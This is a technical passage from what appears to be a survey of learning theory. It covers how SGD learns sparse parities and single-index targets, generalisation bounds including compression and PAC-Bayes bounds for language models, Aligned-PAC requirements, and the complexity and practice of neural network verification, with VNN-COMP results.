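A sparse parity depends on only k of the n bits. If k is constant, the number of candidate sets is polynomial in n, so the barrier is lower. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets, and about 15 examples are enough in principle to distinguish them. Statistical-query learners need on the order of n^k queries.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close SGD comes to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. They varied the initial weights, the loss function and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). They ran each combination 25 times at each of four learning rates. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least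 a fifth of the trials. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD found the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but this did not happen in a million trials. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples SGD drew. Very wide networks also gained little speed, although a random search would benefit from trying more candidates in parallel.

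The gradient in fact contains information about the hidden set from the start. Consider a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, and a loss that rewards correlation with the label. With bits written as ±1, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of

χ_S(x) · xᵢ · [1 if the inputs sum to at least 0, otherwise 0].

The product has k − 1 bits if position i belongs to S, because xᵢ appears twice and cancels, and k + 1 bits otherwise. The bracket is essentially the majority function, which usually correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. For a parity of two bits out of five, the gradient has size 3/16 for the two relevant weights and 1/16 for the others, a ratio of 3 to 1. With 51 inputs, the ratio is 49 to 1.

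Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For constant k it shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. When k grows with n, the gap becomes too small to detect efficiently, which is consistent with the parity barrier.

They also explain the sudden drop in error with a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs. From equal starting values, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1). For k = 3, w would become infinite in a finite time, but it has only doubled after half that time and grown tenfold after 90% of it. The error therefore stays flat for a long time while the relevant weights grow steadily. In ordinary networks too, the largest change in any first-layer weight showed progress while the error remained flat.

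The theorem for ordinary ReLU networks covers fewer settings than the experiments. It requires a special choice of initial weights, an even k and batches of about n^k examples, whereas in the experiments SGD also succeeded with one example at a time. The experiments were small, though, and the running time grew faster on larger inputs than the small cases had suggested.

### Targets that come in steps

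Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it easier to learn. Compare the target x₁x₂x₃ with

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The longer target correlates with the single bit x₁, so a learner can find x₁ by testing each bit. It can then find x₂ by testing the product of x₁ and each remaining bit, and x₃ by testing the product of x₁x₂ and each remaining bit. With 1,000 inputs, this takes about 3,000 tests. The target x₁x₂x₃ has no correlation with any single bit or product of two bits, which leaves about 166 million triples to consider.

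Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz introduced leap complexity in 2023 to measure this difference. For a given ordering of the target's terms, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any single term adds. The leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orderings. The three-term target has leap complexity 1, because each term adds one variable, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap complexity 3.

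They conjectured that SGD needs time of about n^max(L, 2) to learn a target that depends on only a few variables and has leap complexity L. For n = 1,000 inputs, that is about 10^6 steps of computation for the longer target and 10^9 for x₁x₂x₃, ignoring constants and logarithms. They proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

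When a network learns x₁, some of its units develop a large weight on x₁. Their derivatives then depend strongly on x₁, so the term x₁x₂ produces a noticeable gradient for the weight on x₂. The loss falls in stages, with a plateau before the network learns each new group of variables. Furman and colleagues point out that such predictions of the training process cover only particular families of targets.

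### One hidden direction

When the inputs are Gaussian, the label in the corresponding simple case is φ(t), where t is the input's component along one unknown direction. The information exponent measures how hard it is for SGD to find that direction.

The Hermite polynomials t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on are uncorrelated when t is a standard normal variable. The information exponent of φ is the degree of the first one that correlates with φ. It is 2 for t² and 3 for t³ − 3t, but only 1 for t³, because t³ correlates with t.

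A random starting direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction. For information exponent q, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the overlap to the power q − 1. If d = 10,000 and q = 3, the overlap is about 0.01 and the useful part is about 0.0001. The gradient for one example has length about √d, or 100, so nearly all of it is noise.

Averaging over N examples reduces the noise to about √(d/N). The averaged gradient points towards the hidden direction better than a random vector does only if

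d^(−(q−1)/2) / √(d/N) > 1/√d,

which means that N must exceed d^(q−1). In the example this is 10^8, even though a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2021 that SGD with a new example at each step succeeds with about this many, up to logarithmic factors, when q is at least 2.

But this difficulty comes partly from how the algorithm uses the labels. With the usual squared loss and a small output weight, the gradient contains essentially the label times a function of the input. Using another function of the label may give more information about the hidden direction. For φ(t) = t³ − 3t, the label is above 2 only when t is above 2. Averaging the inputs of only those examples therefore gives a vector along the hidden direction, even though averaging label times input over all examples gives zero.

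The generative exponent s allows for such transformations of the label, and is at most 2 for every polynomial. The corresponding limit for statistical-query learners is about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a gradient-based method for a network with one hidden layer that reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. The method generalises earlier techniques such as transforming the labels and reusing batches, and also perturbs the weights.

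For φ(t) = t²exp(−t²), both exponents are 4. In 1,000 dimensions, plain SGD needs on the order of 10^9 fresh examples, while the modified method needs about 10^6. Experiments by Chen and colleagues on this function show roughly the predicted growth with d². A large information exponent thus limits plain SGD, but a modest change to the training method can avoid this limit.

### Lower bounds for ordinary SGD

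The statistical-query model allows errors chosen to hide the target. In real SGD, the error comes from the random choice of examples and can be less harmful. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) lists problems where the model provably underestimates standard SGD, including estimating the mean of a matrix and some sparse prediction tasks.

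They therefore prove limits for SGD directly, without added noise. For a single unit that receives the input x, each update adds a multiple of x to its weight vector. With Gaussian inputs and constant multipliers, the weights would take a random walk with no preferred direction, and in 10,000 dimensions their overlap with any hidden direction would stay near 0.01. In actual training, the multipliers depend on the current example and all earlier ones. The main step of the proof shows that the overlap still stays small for a long time, provided that the average gradient is weak and that rare, very large updates do not dominate.

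The method covers networks of any depth whose first layer is linear. It shows that standard SGD on networks with one hidden layer cannot learn certain periodic functions of one direction from polynomially many examples. It also gives a lower bound of about d^max(q−1, 1) on the number of examples that broad classes of network need to learn a target with information exponent q. These theorems assume that each step uses one new example, but Barzilai and Shamir expect the bounds on the number of examples to hold for larger batches too.

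The obstacle here is a nearly flat loss, not a bad local minimum. The same is true of parity in the tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues. They also prove that from any non-optimal weights, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way, but gradient descent may take extremely long to follow it. At every non-optimal point where gradient descent can get stuck, some tensor has reduced rank, so the network behaves like a smaller one that has yet to learn part of the target.

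### Learning an automaton from its final state

In the hard targets so far, the learner has to find a few hidden bits or a hidden direction. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) studies semiautomata, which are machines that read a string of letters and change state after each one. The learner sees the starting state, the string and the final state, and has to predict the final state for new strings.

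Small automata were already known to be hard for statistical-query learners, because an automaton with 2n + 1 states can compute a parity of n bits. The new proof does not rely on parity. Each letter is assigned a swap of two states, like swapping two cups in the five-cup problem. For each machine and each letter, a coin flip decides whether the letter performs its swap or does nothing.

After a long random string, two such machines with N states agree about one time in N, the rate expected by chance. With high probability over the coin flips, the difference from 1/N is at most (1 − 1/(2N))^T after T letters. For N = 10, this bound falls below one in 3.6 million after 295 letters. The construction contains N! nearly uncorrelated machines, so a learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial, even though the string length and alphabet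 size are only polynomial.

This hardness disappears if the learner also sees the state after every letter. The learner then only has to fill in a table with one entry for each pair of state and letter, and each observed step supplies an entry.

### Learning from intermediate steps

The same approach works for parity. Suppose the hidden set is {2, 5, 7}, with bits written as ±1, and each training example includes the running products x₂, x₂x₅ and x₂x₅x₇. The first product correlates perfectly with bit 2 and not at all with the others. The second product multiplied by the first equals x₅, and the third multiplied by the second equals x₇. Each step takes at most n correlation tests with a generous tolerance, so a parity of all 50 bits takes at most 2,500 tests.

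Huang and colleagues cite several proofs that gradient descent can train transformers to learn parity from worked steps. Such steps can therefore help a transformer learn a task even when suitable weights would solve it in one pass, as is the case with parity.

Their own theorem concerns tasks like the five-cup problem. They train a one-layer transformer on short problems in which every step states the current value, and ask whether it can continue beyond the length of its training examples. At each step the model must attend to the latest value and the next instruction.

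How far training on short problems extends to longer ones depends on how many instructions have the same effect on the current value. When exactly one instruction leads from any given value to any other, as with turning a six-hour clock, attention concentrates sharply on the relevant parts of the text. The model can then solve problems up to a length of d^c, where d is the greatest length the set-up allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In other tasks, many instructions have the same effect. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five cups move the cup in position 1 to position 2. Some attention then goes to irrelevant parts of the text, and the model can solve only problems that are longer than the training problems by a constant factor.

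Huang and colleagues prove that the model can overcome this limit by training on its own solutions. A model trained on solutions of length 2^k learns to solve problems of length 2^(k+1), and its answers become the next training set. Going from 2 steps to 1,024 takes nine doublings. The proof applies to a simplified transformer without position information and to this family of tasks, where the first round of training already supplies correct intermediate values.

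## Guarantees about error on unseen data

A network that labels its training examples correctly may still do badly on new ones. Its error rate on new examples is called the test error, and the difference between test error and training error is the generalisation gap. The simplest way to measure the test error is to hold back some examples from training and count the network's mistakes on them. The training examples can't serve this purpose because training adjusts the network to do well on them. A bound on the gap that needs no held-out data would help explain why training on some examples leads to good predictions on others.

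### Counting what an architecture can compute

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the likely gap between a network's error on a random sample and its error on unseen data, provided the network was chosen before anyone saw the sample. One way to cover a network chosen by training is to prove uniform convergence, which means that training error and test error are close for every function the architecture can compute at once. There can be infinitely many such functions, but the proof compares the m training examples with an imaginary second set of m examples, so only the labels the functions assign to those 2m points matter.

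Let Π(2m) be the largest number of different ways in which the class can label 2m points. In one standard form, the VC bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((8/m) · ln(4Π(2m)/δ)).

If 2m is no larger than the VC dimension d, then Π(2m) is 2^(2m). If 2m is larger than d, Π(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d, which grows only polynomially in m, so the bound shrinks as examples are added. This worst-case guarantee holds for every data distribution.

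Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels in its binary digits, which later layers read out. In their construction, a network with 503 layers and 13,202 weights can label a million points in every possible way by storing the labels in 10,000 numbers of 100 binary digits each.

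Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a more ordinary network for *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. It has five layers, with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a data set with 60,000 training images. A version with a single yes-or-no output would have about 3.95 million weights, and by an explicit bound from Bartlett and colleagues, its VC dimension would be at most about 280 million.

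Since 2m = 120,000 is far below this, the only value we can use for Π(2m) is 2^120,000. The bound becomes √(16 ln 2), or about 3.33, so it guarantees only that the test error is at most 333 percentage points above the training error. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. We would need about 12 billion images to bring the bound below 100%, or about 170 million if the VC dimension were only as large as the number of weights.

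### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can do well on every target. Suppose a learner sees m examples with yes-or-no labels, and there are more than 2m possible inputs. Then there is a target function and a distribution of inputs for which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's rule errs on at least 1/8 of new examples, even though the target function itself makes no errors.

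The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs, each labeled by a coin flip. The examples reveal at most half of the labels, and on the rest the learner is wrong half the time on average. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so its average error on some target must also be at least 1/4. Since the error never exceeds 1, the error on that target must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. In 1996, David Wolpert proved a related theorem that all learners perform equally well on unseen inputs when averaged evenly over all targets.

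Some learners can still be better than others in practice, because almost all of the targets in Wolpert's average are tables without any pattern. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, while networks that can be described in 100,000 bits compute at most 2^100,000 of them. A learner can do well on these and badly on the rest without contradicting the theorem. It only needs a bias toward some functions over others, and whether that bias suits real data is an empirical question.

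*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that infinitely many functions can match the training data but differ on other inputs. Choices such as the architecture, optimiser and order of the data determine which of these functions a network learns.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same architectures again with the same settings. These are the results without explicit regularisation, meaning measures such as a penalty on large weights:

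| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

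Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels.

Any bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the actual gap is about 14 points. Including the optimiser and its settings in the bound does not help, because Zhang and colleagues used the same ones for both sets of labels.

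Training can reach more than a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited to simple functions could not have fitted the random labels. Explicit regularisation also doesn't explain the small Inception network's test accuracy, which was 85.75% without it and 89.05% with a weight penalty and randomly cropped images. A useful bound therefore has to depend on the labels or on the particular network that training finds.

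### The argument against uniform convergence

Many later bounds used properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from the initial weights. Nagarajan and Kolter tested several of these bounds on their MNIST network, training with one example per step. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell to roughly 37% of its earlier value, but the bounds grew almost fivefold. This mismatch was smaller with larger batches.

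They then showed that in some cases uniform convergence itself is the problem. Their simplest example is a linear classifier for labels y = ±1. Each input has a few signal coordinates that determine the label and D noise coordinates unrelated to it. Training adds y times each training input to the weights. The classifier's output multiplied by the correct label measures how well it does on an input, and is positive when the answer is correct.

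- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(m/D). If D is 10,000 times m, this is only 0.32, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, the noise coordinates also match their own contribution to the weights. This adds about 32, for a total of about 36.
- If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier is then wrong on every one of these inputs.

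The reversed data set is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence lets us ignore some unlikely data sets, but we must ignore the same ones for every classifier. If we can ignore at most a quarter of the probability, some data set and its reversed version must both remain. The classifier trained on the first has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in the second. Any two-sided uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 100%, even if we apply it only to classifiers that training produces.

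Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to separate points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even though its test error was small.

These results apply only to two-sided bounds, which control the gap in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the results don't contradict the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. That theorem concerns learning under every distribution, while the counterexamples concern one algorithm and one distribution.

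Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still be part of the explanation. It can bound the error of a simpler surrogate for the trained network, and a separate argument can bound the difference between the two. In the linear example, the classifier without its noise weights is a natural surrogate.

### Bounds from short descriptions

Compression is another way to obtain a simpler version of a network. If m examples train a network that can be compressed to K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

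test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

The proof has three steps.

1. For one network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²).
2. Choose a code for networks before seeing the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. For any such code, the sum of 2^(−K) over all networks is at most 1. We can therefore allow a network with a K-bit codeword a failure probability of δ·2^(−K), and the total stays at or below δ.
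3. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for t gives the square root above. The bound holds for all networks in the code at once, so it also holds for the one that training selects.

With ten million examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to a million bits has a test error at most about 0.19 above its training error. With a billion bits, the added term is about 5.9, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only if the network compresses to fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

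This bound can still be useful despite Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because K depends on what the network has learned. A network that fits random labels in ten categories must store about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per example, since the labels cannot be compressed. The added term is then about 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description.

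The code can also use anything fixed before the examples arrive. If a user keeps a language model unchanged and only searches for a good prompt, the description only needs to contain the prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits. This adds about 0.11 to the error bound with 10,000 examples, but 1.05 with 100. A code that gives shorter codewords to natural-sounding text might need only 80 bits, which would reduce the added term for 100 examples to 0.55. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses codes of this kind, in the form of probability distributions over prompts.

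PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from single networks to networks drawn at random from a distribution. A distribution P over networks, fixed before seeing the training data, replaces the code, and training produces a second distribution Q around good weights. The KL divergence of Q from P, which measures how far Q departs from P, replaces K ln 2 in the bound, plus a small additional term. This divergence can be much smaller than K ln 2 for a code that stores exact weights, because Q only has to specify each weight as precisely as the task requires.

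According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network with random weights on MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues later obtained one for compressed networks on ImageNet. The paper's objection is that such results may not hold for the original, uncompressed network.

### Bounds for language models

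It is harder to prove guarantees for language models because the tokens in a document depend on one another. If each whole document counts as one example, a modern model has hundreds of times more weights than examples. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless obtained non-vacuous bounds in 2024. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes their method, SubLoRA, which trains the weights along only a small number of directions. But *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model must be compressed by a factor of more than 100, which severely damages it.

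Lotfi and colleagues then developed bounds that count tokens instead of documents as examples, and Finzi and colleagues improved them. These bounds limit the model's average loss when each token in the training text is redrawn given the actual text before it. Counting tokens provides far more examples, but the bounds don't guarantee anything about new documents, where the text before each token would also be different.

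The loss is measured in nats per token. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Let C be the compressed size of the model in nats (bits times ln 2) divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out a negligible term, the gap is then at most

C · ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Any loss caused by the compression comes on top.

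Finzi and colleagues applied their theory to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight. In a typical case with 3 bits per weight, they estimate a bound of about 1.8 nats on the gap between training loss and loss on unseen data. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the loss on unseen data is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, a bound that is loose but far from vacuous. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 45 tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss.

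A larger model has more weights to store, so storing them at a fixed precision gives a code that grows with the model whatever it has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by encoding the training process:

1. A "teacher" model trains on real data. At each step, a "student" model generates a numbered list of possible training batches, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
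2. A selection rule picks one of these batches so that it is distributed like a batch from the teacher. The student trains on it, and the code records only its number.
3. Anyone with the recorded numbers can repeat the student's training and obtain exactly the same student.

If teacher and student agree, almost any candidate is suitable, and its number takes only a few bits. If a suitable batch appears once in a thousand candidates, its number takes about ten bits. The number of bits therefore depends on how much the student still has to learn from the teacher, not directly on how many weights there are.

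For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues report a code length of around 1 bit per weight. With the other values from Finzi and colleagues' example, the formula bounds the gap at about 0.66 nats at 1 bit per weight, compared with 2.1 nats at 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues report that their bounds for models with about a billion weights are tighter than any earlier ones, including a bound that assumes 4-bit compression loses no accuracy. The bounds also tighten as models grow. Extrapolating this trend indefinitely would bring the bound on the gap to zero.

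The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher or any other model trained in the usual way. Producing the code would take time exponential in the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the team calculated only the code's length, which is all the bound uses.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead describes a model through a limited set of internal features. Specifying 1,000 features from a list of 100,000 takes about 8,100 bits, however many weights the model has. The bound must also include the loss from replacing the model's internal values with this simpler description, so it is useful only if a short list of features captures most of what the model does.

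### When new data come from somewhere else

All these bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. They also concern average error, so a network that meets them can still fail on particular inputs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on sand.

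The simplest way to relax the assumption is to limit how much the distribution can change. If no event becomes more than 5 percentage points more likely, a network with 1% error before the change has at most 6% error after it. But such a limit is usually impractical to verify for complex data such as images.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed a weaker condition that considers only the differences between the two distributions that functions in the chosen class can detect. Unlabelled examples can reveal these differences. Their bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single function in the class achieves on both distributions. Estimating this error requires labels from the new distribution, which are usually unavailable.

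Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose Aligned-PAC learning, which replaces the single training objective with a collection of requirements, each consisting of a loss function, a data distribution and a highest acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in dangerous situations. Imitating humans more closely than the first requirement demands cannot make up for failing the second. The aim is to find a model that is unlikely to violate a requirement drawn at random from a stated distribution over requirements.

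We can test a finished model by drawing n requirements at random, evaluating the model on k new examples for each, and accepting it only if its average loss is acceptable on every requirement drawn. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and we want to reject a model that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. Testing 185 requirements with 35 examples each, or 6,475 examples in all, limits the chance of wrongly accepting such a model to 1%, because 35 examples reveal a violation of that size at least half the time. The test requires no assumption about the architecture, since the model is fixed beforehand.

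Training a model to meet the requirements is harder. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a procedure that trains a series of models, each time putting more weight on requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of them at random for each use. It assumes that some single model meets almost every requirement by a margin, and that training always finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. For 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the theorem requires about 29,500 trained models. Its guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. It is an open question how many requirements a learner must train on before it will also meet new ones.

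The framework still assumes that future requirements come from the same distribution as the ones tested. If the distribution leaves out a type of situation, the test will never sample it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could help write requirements and look for missing ones, but they warn that the agent and the model under test might have the same blind spots.

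## Verifying a trained network

The guarantees in the previous section concern average error, whereas verification means checking whether a property holds on every input in a region. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) defines the problem by a network, a set of inputs and a property that should hold on the whole set. In the most common example, the set contains every image that differs from a given picture by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and the property is that the network gives them all the same label. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual colour scale, but a 32 × 32 colour picture still has about 10^1,466 such images around it, too many to test one by one.

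### From a formula to a network

The ReLU versions of logic gates already gave NP-hardness for inputs of 0 or 1. Verifiers usually work with regions of real numbers, which need an extra step. Take the formula

(x OR y OR z) AND ((NOT x) OR (NOT y) OR z).

It is an instance of 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three variables per clause, which is still NP-hard. Give each clause a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, and add them up:

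V = ReLU(1 − x − y − z) + ReLU(x + y − z − 1).

At x = y = 1, z = 0, the second clause is false and V is 1. At x = 1, y = z = 0, both clauses are true and V is 0.

With real inputs, however, V can be 0 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. If every variable is 1/2, the three terms in each clause add up to 3/2, so every ReLU outputs 0 whatever the formula. We therefore need a test that only 0 and 1 pass. The equation |x − 1/2| − 1/2 = 0 is such a test, and two ReLUs can compute the absolute value:

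|x − 1/2| = ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x).

Let B be the sum of 1/2 − |x − 1/2| over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this is the total distance of the variables from their nearest whole numbers. The network outputs T = V + B. Neither part is negative on these inputs, so T is 0 only where every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "T is above 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The network has one hidden layer with one unit per clause and two per variable, eight in total here.

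A fast verifier would thus decide satisfiability quickly, so determining whether a violation exists is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because a certificate can list which ReLUs are active at a violating input. Once these are fixed, the network is linear and linear programming can find such an input. Determining whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, and determining whether the property holds everywhere is coNP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017 together with Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness, and showed that a single hidden layer is enough for hardness.

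### Approximation, counting and transformers

Allowing a margin of error does not make the worst case easier. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any point in the region. Rounding its variables to 0 or 1 makes some clause false. Let s be the total distance that rounding moves that clause's variables. Before rounding, the clause's ReLU outputs at least 1 − s and B is at least s, so T is at least 1. The smallest value of T is therefore 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not. A fast way to estimate this minimum to within 0.4 would also be a fast way to decide satisfiability. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000, so no fixed tolerance helps.

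Counting violations is harder still. An exact count is #P-hard, because the number of 0/1 inputs with T = 0 equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula (six in the example). Even approximating the count to within a factor of two is NP-hard, because it requires distinguishing zero violations from one or more.

Input length adds a further difficulty for transformers. Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange showed in 2024 that no algorithm can always decide whether some input sequence makes a given transformer encoder output "yes", at least for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. The sequence can be as long as necessary, so it can contain a proposed solution to an undecidable problem, and the transformer only has to check that solution.

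The question becomes decidable if every number has a fixed number of bits, but some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard. This means they are at least as hard as every problem whose yes-answers can be checked in exponential time, given a certificate of exponential length. NEXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve these versions, even if P = NP. Limiting the input length makes the number of inputs finite, but with 50,000 possible tokens and a context of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,200,000 possible inputs.

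### How verifiers work

Verifiers avoid testing inputs one at a time by computing bounds that hold for a whole region. Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2 and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network's output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose we want to prove that the output never falls below 0.

Interval propagation computes the range of each unit in turn. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2. The input to the second lies between −3 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x. An output of −1, for example, would require the first unit to be 0, which happens only when x is at most 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only at x = 2.

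Linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Over the whole range, the second unit lies on or below the line (x + 2)/4, which joins its values at the two ends. The first unit lies on or above the line ax for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

f(x) ≥ ax − (x + 2)/4.

With a = 1/4, x cancels and the bound is −1/2, which is better but not enough to prove the property.

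Splitting the range at x = 0 completes the proof. When x is at most 0, both units and the output are 0. When x is at least 0, the first unit equals x and the second is at most x/2, so the output is at least x/2, which is never negative.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 0 | 1 |
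| True range | 0 | 1 |

Verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds for a region and stop if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise they split the region, usually by whether a particular ReLU is active, and repeat the process on each part. A ReLU that is always active or always inactive on the region needs no split. If 50 ReLUs need splits, there could be 2^50, or about 10^15, cases, so the method is practical only if most branches end early.

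The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way on graphics processors. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it adjusts slopes such as *a* by gradient ascent and builds the conditions from each split into its bounds. It also adds inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds.

### What verifiers can check today

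VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on standard problems and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, which grew to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92.1%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

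SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

The networks range from about a hundred weights to 138 million, but the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some networks with tens of millions of weights have only two or five inputs that vary. The 138-million-weight image classifier is used in only 18 problems, and in some of those only one pixel changes. Almost a third of all the problems use small text classifiers with 128 hidden units. Because the teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, the 93.8% is not an estimate of the share of real problems that verifiers can solve.

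Transformers are harder to verify. The benchmark for image transformers uses two models with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the property being verified allows each colour value to change by only 1/255. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and over 10 million times as many as these transformers. No verifier in the competition comes close to handling a frontier model, though proofs that use an understood mechanism inside a network may scale better than general-purpose splitting.

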